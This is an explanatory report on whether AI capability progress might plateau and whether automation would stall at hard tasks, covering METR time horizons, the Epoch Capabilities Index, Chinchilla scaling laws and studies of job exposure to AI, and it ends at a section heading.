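# Whether AI progress could plateau, and whether automation of work would stall at the hardest tasks

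## The two questions and the terms needed to follow them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with text, code and images have improved quickly since about 2020, mainly because the companies that build them have used more computing power, more data and better methods each year. There are two separate questions about what comes next. The first is whether AI progress might plateau, meaning that systems stop improving, or nearly stop, because some of those inputs run short or no longer help. The second is whether automation, the transfer of work from people to machines, might stall once machines have taken the easier tasks, because the remaining ones are hard and the economy still needs them done.

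Either could happen without the other. For example, AI could keep advancing in mathematics for years without automating any more jobs, since hardly anyone is paid to work on problems like the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 says that certain points connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. By 2020 mathematicians had proved it for about 42% of those points. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to try the problem, and the model raised the figure to more than 66%. A proof for all the points followed in November.

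If every developer stopped improving its models tomorrow, AI would still take over more work, because organisations adopt it slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that medical AI systems which match human diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years before wide use, while regulators approve them and hospitals integrate them and train doctors. A model that never improved again could displace work throughout that time. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also separates capability from adoption. It sorts its scenarios by whether capability progress has slowed, continued or accelerated, and lists adoption and labour displacement as separate uncertainties.

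AI in December 2026 can do far more than the chatbots of 2024. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) estimates that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Models also work as agents, which means that software connects them to tools and runs them in a loop, often in large groups. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a field to work in but no scientific ideas, and within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas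 of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect a full review to take them months, and have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. Progress is uneven, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first in September on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, but it led only in mathematics and not in software engineering.

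### Plateau, slowdown, growth, acceleration

A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of capability gain to near zero. In a slowdown, the rate falls but gains continue. Under steady exponential growth, capability multiplies by the same factor every year, and under acceleration that factor rises. The made-up values below show each path. They measure a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, in hours of a human expert's time.

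| Path | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Slowdown | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 11 |
| Steady exponential growth | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Acceleration | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 240 |

All four paths are identical up to year 2, so no one could tell from the numbers at that point which path they were on. Even in year 3, a noisy test might not distinguish 4.1 from 5.6, which is why the definition of a plateau needs the word "lasting". By year 5, the path in the slowdown row adds about three hours a year, more than it ever added before growth slowed. Its progress is therefore faster when measured in hours but slower when measured in percentages.

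The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published four scenarios for AI in 2030 that correspond roughly to these rows, and Bengio and colleagues pair each with a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then their speed levelled off at around 500 knots. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after its golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s. Computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in late 2025, considered all four scenarios plausible and found little agreement among experts on which was most likely. The aircraft precedent is also relevant to automation, because air travel kept growing for decades after airliners stopped getting faster.

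Progress can stay steady despite diminishing returns if the input grows fast enough. People often mistake diminishing returns for a plateau, but the term means only that each equal addition of an input yields a smaller gain than the one before. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) adds 10 points to some score. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 extra units, the next 10 points take 90 more, and the 10 after that take 900, so returns diminish steeply. But *Trends in AI*, a set of running measurements by the research group Epoch AI, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. At that pace the imaginary score would rise by 7 points every year. It would level off only if compute stopped growing or if further tenfold increases stopped raising the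 score, and these would have different causes.

### How developers make a model, and what happens when it runs

A current model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining. The developer feeds the network a very large body of text, the network predicts each next piece, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of pieces takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how far the error falls as the model, the data and the compute grow.

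A pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge about the world but is not yet very good at carrying out tasks. Developers improve it with further training, mainly reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. People can supply the scores by saying which of two answers they prefer. For tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with tests, scoring can be automated and run at enormous volume. Since 2024 developers have used this kind of training to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to Epoch AI, progress sped up when these models arrived, with the highest ECI score rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in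 this way.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The computation the model then uses on a task is called inference compute. Using more of it usually improves the same model's results, because the model can write a longer chain of steps, try several approaches and compare them, or work as many copies at once. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a large example from September 2026, when about ten thousand agents running an internal OpenAI model worked for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word) to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. What a model can do therefore depends partly on how much someone is prepared to spend on running it and on the software around it, both of which can change after training.

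Because compute and methods improve together, researchers combine them in one quantity, effective compute. The definition is a product:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from better methods

If a developer uses 4 times as much training compute as a year ago, and its methods now need only a third as much compute to reach a given capability, its effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12 times. This means that with last year's methods, it would have needed 12 times last year's compute to build an equally good model. After two such years, effective compute would have grown 144 times. If the supply of chips stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still triple every year.

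That last inference is weaker than it looks because it depends on the two factors being independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that they are not. Its experiments compare the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI's essay *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations of training and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that amount. Some of the 3 in "4 × 3" may therefore exist only because of the 4, and would shrink if compute stopped growing. However, the experiments were small, and the study extrapolates their results across about five powers of ten to reach the size of real models.

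Nobody knows the efficiency factor well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better pretraining methods alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, or about 2.7 times a year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The Epoch AI essay also counts later training stages. Its author guesses about 10 times a year and would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 50. The essay attributes much of the gain to better training data, so the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is a little misleading.

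### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide a job into tasks and ask whether a machine can do each one. This approach goes back to a 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane, who classified tasks as routine or non-routine and as cognitive or manual. According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), they held that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more useful in non-routine ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo later added that while machines take over some tasks, new ones appear in which people have the advantage. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) explains that demand for labour can therefore fall in one place and rise in another.

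The usual list of tasks is O\*NET, a database kept by the US Department of Labor. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, count 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in it, about 18.5 per occupation. A teacher, for example, marks homework and keeps order in a classroom. Software that does the marking changes how the teacher spends the week, but the school still needs a teacher.

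Most of the large numbers in public debate measure exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. The best-known scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 counted a task as exposed if access to a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. By that definition, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had half or more. A person still does a task that takes half as long, so these figures don't directly measure how many jobs will be lost. The scores also depend on which model rates the tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of the exercise with three newer models doing the rating, in which average exposure varied 3.6-fold between models. Their ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and for work that mixes thinking with physical activity.

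Even where AI really can do a task, several steps separate that fact from a lost job.

A system that succeeds in a test may not be able to repeat that success. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems in late 2025 completed half of the software tasks that take a person a little over two hours. At an 80% success rate, the task length fell to about 25 minutes. Newer models have moved well past both figures, but an employer who needs the work to be right nearly every time still has a stricter standard than the one used for headline results. Bengio and colleagues think even 80% is too low for unsupervised use in many professions.

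A task that AI does reliably may still not be worth automating. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as economically exposed only if the technology is good, dependable and cheap enough for typical employers to cut the human labour they put into it. Li and colleagues model how far a firm would automate a task. Accuracy gets more expensive the closer it comes to perfect, so a firm that minimises costs pays for improvement only until the next gain costs more than the wages it saves. Often that point comes well before full automation, and people handle what is left. The team applied the model to 420 tasks that depend on vision, such as inspecting things, and found that a single firm would profit from automating work that accounts for only about 11% of the pay attached to them. The share rises sharply if one supplier can spread the development cost over the whole economy, so better business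 arrangements can extend automation even if the best achievable AI model does not improve. These estimates cover only computer vision. The team expects language models to follow the same pattern but has not measured this.

Nor does a job disappear because some of its tasks do. It can survive on a bottleneck task, one that the output depends on and that faster work elsewhere cannot replace. In a study of labour market impacts from March 2026, Anthropic compared theoretical exposure with what people actually used Claude for. In computing and mathematical occupations 94% of tasks were exposed, and Claude covered 33%. The exposure scores date from early 2023, so many of these tasks had been waiting for three years. Anthropic suggests legal constraints, missing software and the need for human checking among the reasons, as well as limits of the models themselves. Doctors' offices could in theory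 use a language model to speed up the authorisation of repeat prescriptions, for instance, but the company had not seen Claude do it. (The study counts only Claude's traffic, so it understates the use of AI as a whole.)

The study found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, using a method that could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. Hiring of young people may have slowed, however. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was about 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic also cites an earlier forecast that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

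## How a plateau would show in measurements of AI capability

Scores on most AI tests eventually level off, even while models keep improving. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is the share that a model gets right. No score can exceed 100%, so a model that only just answers everything looks the same as one that could answer much harder questions. Very weak models also look the same as each other, because they all score zero. A benchmark can therefore separate models only while their scores are in between, and recent models have passed through that range quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that most benchmarks stop being useful too soon to show a long-run trend. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score near the top.

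In the made-up example below, four models come out a year apart, and each improves on the one before it by the same amount.

| Model | Capability | Score on an easy test | Score on a hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| D | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

On the easy test, scores rise by 38, 10 and then 2 points, which might well look like a plateau to anyone who had only that test. On the hard test, scores rise by 10, 38 and 38 points over the same years.

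The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works backwards from the score columns to the capability column. It uses item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing. Each model gets one capability number, each test gets a difficulty and a steepness, and the formula for a score is:

score = σ(steepness × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero. A computer searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the recorded scores. In the example, both tests have a steepness of 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 4. Models A and D can be compared even if they took different tests, because B and C took both, and their scores determine how much harder the second test is. When a test saturates, Epoch AI can extend the scale upwards by adding a harder one.

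A plateau in ECI would be a long run of new models with nearly the same score, on tests that still had room at the top. Smaller changes are harder to interpret, because an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that benchmark scores rank models but do not measure the distances between them, since one extra point might reflect a small step in ability or a huge one. Questions about acceleration or slowdown need those distances, and the logistic formula supplies them only by assumption. The objection has less force against a true plateau, because the ranking alone would show that new models had stopped beating old ones on tests with room left.

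### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expresses capability in a unit that people already understand, which is human working time. Its suite, as it stood from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each one automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, typically about four attempts each, and averages the times of those who succeed. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. METR then runs each model several times on every task and fits this equation:

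p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For example, if h is two hours and β is 1 (with natural logarithms), the model should succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks.

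The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them, and a model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

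The equation sets no upper limit on h, so the horizon can keep growing as long as METR keeps adding longer tasks. If the logarithm of h rises in a straight line with release date, growth is exponential, and the slope gives the doubling time. METR's first paper, in March 2025, found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. If growth slowed, the doubling time would lengthen, and in a plateau it would increase without limit.

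To detect either, METR needs tasks that the best models still fail, and these began to run out in early 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January expansion of the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31. Even with the new tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, was 2.3 times the estimate.

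That month Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest horizon that any model would have by the end of 2026. Opus 4.5 was at about 5 hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the recent, faster pace continued, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By March Cotra had given up on the forecast, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) guessed that the figure for the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. (Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also exceeded the expectations set out in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.)

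The 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the number literally and relied more on the raw results. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated human time above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, there is very little data left for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to half.

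METR added a notice in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that these could not put an upper bound on what the model could do (METR, 2026). It described the results as consistent with a model roughly on trend, though they would probably also have been consistent with one well above trend.

### The update of November 2026

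METR published its next full measurement on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so horizons grow roughly tenfold a year. At seven months per doubling, they would grow a little more than threefold. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite has more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that models were weaker where a task called for judgment. The main public measure therefore showed no plateau in late 2026, at least on tasks that a computer can check.

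The intervals around individual models are still wide, and the update's full title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Part of the reason is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says that many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about a hundred thousand dollars to make. Timing humans on long tasks soon costs more than that. To get four attempts at each of 30 tasks that last 100 hours, METR would have to pay for 12,000 hours of expert work, or about six years of one person's time, and models might pass the tasks before the experts had finished. METR can estimate the times instead, but then the horizon depends on how well people guess the length of work that nobody has done under test conditions.

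Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the level of METR's time horizon trend more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two professionals would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that lengthens all the task times by the same factor does not affect the doubling time, because it multiplies every model's horizon equally. However, an error that grows with task length would make the doubling time wrong. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without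 more data from METR.

### The claim that growth had passed its midpoint

A sigmoid, or S-curve, looks like an exponential at first, becomes roughly straight, and then levels off. Its inflection point is where it stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as they supported exponential growth.

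The team took the 15 models that METR had labelled as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve to their horizons:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

METR had considered a sigmoid in its first paper and placed the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it at 6 June 2025, a date that had already passed. Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These numbers make sense only if the horizons are in minutes, so typical errors were about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

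They also offered an explanation, which is more interesting than the curve. On their account, progress came in two waves. Developers first improved the base model by adding data and size, until further scaling became too expensive. The second wave came from reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Since a reasoning method is of little use without a good base model, the second formula multiplies the two components:

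h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each component follows its own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. In the fit, the base component's inflection point falls on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component's on 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. When Ge and colleagues replaced the two sigmoids with exponentials, the error rose from 204 to 2,875.

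They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to offer a firm forecast of their own.

### Testing the sigmoid against later models

The gap between 27 and 340 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Both numbers measure how well the curves match the data they were fitted to, and the sigmoid has three adjustable parameters where the exponential has two. More importantly, squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the models with the longest horizons. Predicting 100 minutes for a model that managed 110 adds 100 to the total, while predicting 8 minutes for a model that managed 4 adds only 16, even though the second prediction is wrong by a factor of two. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where an error of a factor of two counts the same at any length. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid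 to the minutes and then compared both curves in minutes, a comparison they acknowledge is unfair.

METR gives another reason to distrust any sigmoid fitted here. The early part of a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. A better test is to calculate the ceiling and check whether later models stayed below it.

The curve's ceiling can be calculated from its value at the inflection date. At the inflection, σ equals one half, so h is γ/2, and the curve can never exceed twice that value. Ge and colleagues do not state γ, but METR measured several models released around June 2025, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the values.

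| Model | Release | Horizon | Ceiling if this was the value at the inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 3 h 4 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | 3 h 40 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 34 min |

A straight line between o3 and Grok 4 gives a time horizon of about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, the date of the supposed inflection. The sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection, or roughly three and a half hours. The GPT-5 row gives the sigmoid a higher ceiling than it should have, because that model came out two months after the inflection date.

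The single sigmoid is wrong, because models have exceeded all three ceilings. Opus 4.5 was already above them, at about 5 hours. METR published that estimate on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but Opus 4.5 was not among the 15 models. The estimate is noisy and only slightly above the highest ceiling, so it would not settle much by itself. Opus 4.6 provides stronger evidence. Its estimate is about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its very wide interval, 5.3 hours, is above the highest ceiling of 4 hours 34 minutes. METR changed its task suite between the two estimates, but the change would have to have inflated horizons by a factor of about 2.6 to bring the central estimate below that ceiling. Horizons then grew for nine more months. At the 3.6-month doubling time in the November update, 12 hours in February would become about 70 hours by November. That is an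 extrapolation and not a measurement of any model, but it is about 20 times the ceiling that the June 2025 inflection implies.

The two-component model is harder to reject because it allows for growth until mid-2026. A doubling time is an average over many AI models, so a slowdown in the last few months would barely change it. However, the two-component model predicted that horizons would flatten from about July, and the November update does not support that.

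What survives is the idea of stacked sigmoids. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a product of k sigmoids whose inflections are evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection the product grows exponentially, in proportion to e<sup>kx</sup>, where x is time. After the last one it is nearly flat. In between, it behaves approximately like this, with α as the gap between inflections:

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

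The growth rate, which is the slope of the logarithm of this expression, is k − x/α. Each component that passes its inflection therefore lowers the growth rate by about one. With four components, the rate starts at 4, drops to about 3 after the first passes its inflection, then to 2 and 1, and ends near zero. On a noisy chart, the early part of this decline could easily be mistaken for steady exponential growth.

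But the theorem assumes that all the components are there from the start, with none added later. Doubling times should then get longer, but they fell from about 210 days to 135 and then to about 110. In terms of the theorem, developers must have been adding new sources of improvement, or getting more out of existing ones, at least as fast as old ones ran out. An exponential fit gives no reason why they should continue to do so. Ge and colleagues got the dates wrong, but they are right that a forecast depends on whether to expect another advance as large as reasoning, and that this can't be determined from the horizon data.

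### Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress

A straight line on METR's chart is easy to interpret only if each doubling of the horizon is about as hard as the one before. In October 2026, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's equation assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data, requiring that longer tasks not be easier on average. The resulting curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

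This mostly changes the history of models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons fell in the flat stretch, but it doesn't undermine the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly.

The result matters more for future measurements, because nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks that take people longer than about a day. Another flat stretch there could make horizons rise sharply after a modest gain in ability. If the curve turns steep instead, horizons could stall while models kept improving at everything else, and the plateau on the chart would come from the choice of tasks.

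Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces, and a multi-year project nearly always does. An AI agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up and keeping good records. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring long tasks by how many days they would take a large team rather than one person.

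Measured progress also depends on which tasks are chosen, even among tasks of the same length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures that consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers can automate the scoring in RL. It did not find acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, though there was too little early data to be sure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the usual charts with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that forecasters infer from ECI were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam's comparison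 converts ECI to hours, which adds error, and some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But if the comparison is roughly right, progress on everyday research work could slow without a visible change in ECI.

### How much the public record can show

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined whether public records up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems could support a forecast with a specific date. METR supplied 52 of the quantitative results, or 73%. These results are useful, but they are not independent, because they all come from one set of tasks and a flaw in those tasks could affect all of them.

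Costa also compared seven models that METR had run on both its old suite and the one it introduced in January 2026. When the horizon doubled on the old suite, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old suite would therefore be about 5.8 months on the new one for the same models. Some of the apparent speed-up between METR's first paper and its later figures may come from the change of test. With only seven models, the size of this effect is uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from almost no effect to nearly twice the estimate.

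Developers also withhold much of what an outsider would need. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Developers' figures for training compute are also scarce. In Costa's sample, 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026, had no public estimate. METR had no horizon for any of the 35 systems with downloadable weights, and only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a horizon. If horizons stopped growing now, outsiders could probably see it within a year, but they would struggle to tell whether developers had stopped adding compute or whether adding compute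 no longer helped.

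## Diminishing returns in pretraining

Researchers can measure returns to pretraining more exactly than returns to most other inputs, because pretraining has a single score. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", the correct token. The penalty is 2.30 for a probability of 10%, 0.69 for 50%, and zero for 100%. The average penalty over text that the model did not see in training is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

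### The formula

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in work with OpenAI, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, data and compute grow, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and concluded instead that the model and the data should grow at the same rate. They built a model called Chinchilla on that principle, and it outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that was four times its size and had used about the same compute.

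Their formula for the loss L has three terms:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. It is above zero because even a perfect reader cannot be sure which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. These two terms make up the reducible loss, and both must shrink for the total to approach E. If developers ran out of new text, for example, the third term would stop falling however large they made the model.

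The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper, by reading the loss off the colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again. They had become suspicious partly because the original error margins were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The original constants also implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per weight, while Chinchilla itself had used 20. The cause turned out to be mundane. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors where it should have summed them, which made the fitting software stop too early, and rounding in the published paper made the fit worse still. The corrected formula is:

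L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>

It gives an ideal ratio of around 20 tokens per weight, in agreement with the way DeepMind trained Chinchilla.

### What ten times the compute buys

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739, of which about 0.157 is reducible.

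Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer with ten times as much compute should therefore increase N and D by a factor of about 3.2 each, which shrinks the two loss terms that depend on them by about a third. Each further tenfold increase in compute has the same proportional effect.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
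| Chinchilla | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 10 times | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 times | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 times | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 times | 0.030 | 1.848 | 0.015 |

Reducing loss by the same amount again requires a larger multiple of compute each time. The first reduction of 0.053 takes ten times Chinchilla's compute. The second requires another 53-fold increase, to about 530 times Chinchilla's compute. No amount of compute could produce a third, because only 0.051 of reducible loss would be left.

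If compute grew fivefold each year, as described earlier, the reducible loss would shrink by about a quarter each year. Each year's absolute drop in loss would therefore be smaller than the last, even though spending on compute kept rising exponentially.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

The small reductions in average loss in the table can reflect large improvements on the tokens that matter most to users. Most tokens are easy to predict. In a computer program, many are brackets, spaces or repeated names, which even weak models predict well. Improvement has to come from the remaining tokens, including those where the writer made a decision. Suppose that one token in a hundred involves such a decision, and that a better model raises the probability it assigns to the correct token in these cases from 2% to 40%. The loss on those tokens falls from 3.9 to 0.9, but this lowers the average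 over all tokens by only 0.03, slightly more than the gain from the third tenfold increase in compute in the table above.

According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that trained GPT-4.5 thought of pretraining as compression. In their view, a model that predicts unseen text well must have found structure in the world that produced the text, so small reductions in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour.

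There is some evidence that certain abilities emerge only once a model's loss falls below a threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that models with the same loss performed about equally well, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. On certain tasks, all the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a particular value, after which they improved. A developer approaching such a threshold would see loss fall slowly for a long time without any improvement on that task.

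*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law describes how the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests changes with the training budget, as long as the ratio of tokens to weights stays fixed. Developers can therefore sometimes forecast test scores directly from the training budget, but only for existing tests on which small models score above chance. Nobody has a formula, for example, for the loss at which a model becomes able to do original mathematics.

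Loss also does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

### Returns worse than the formula predicts

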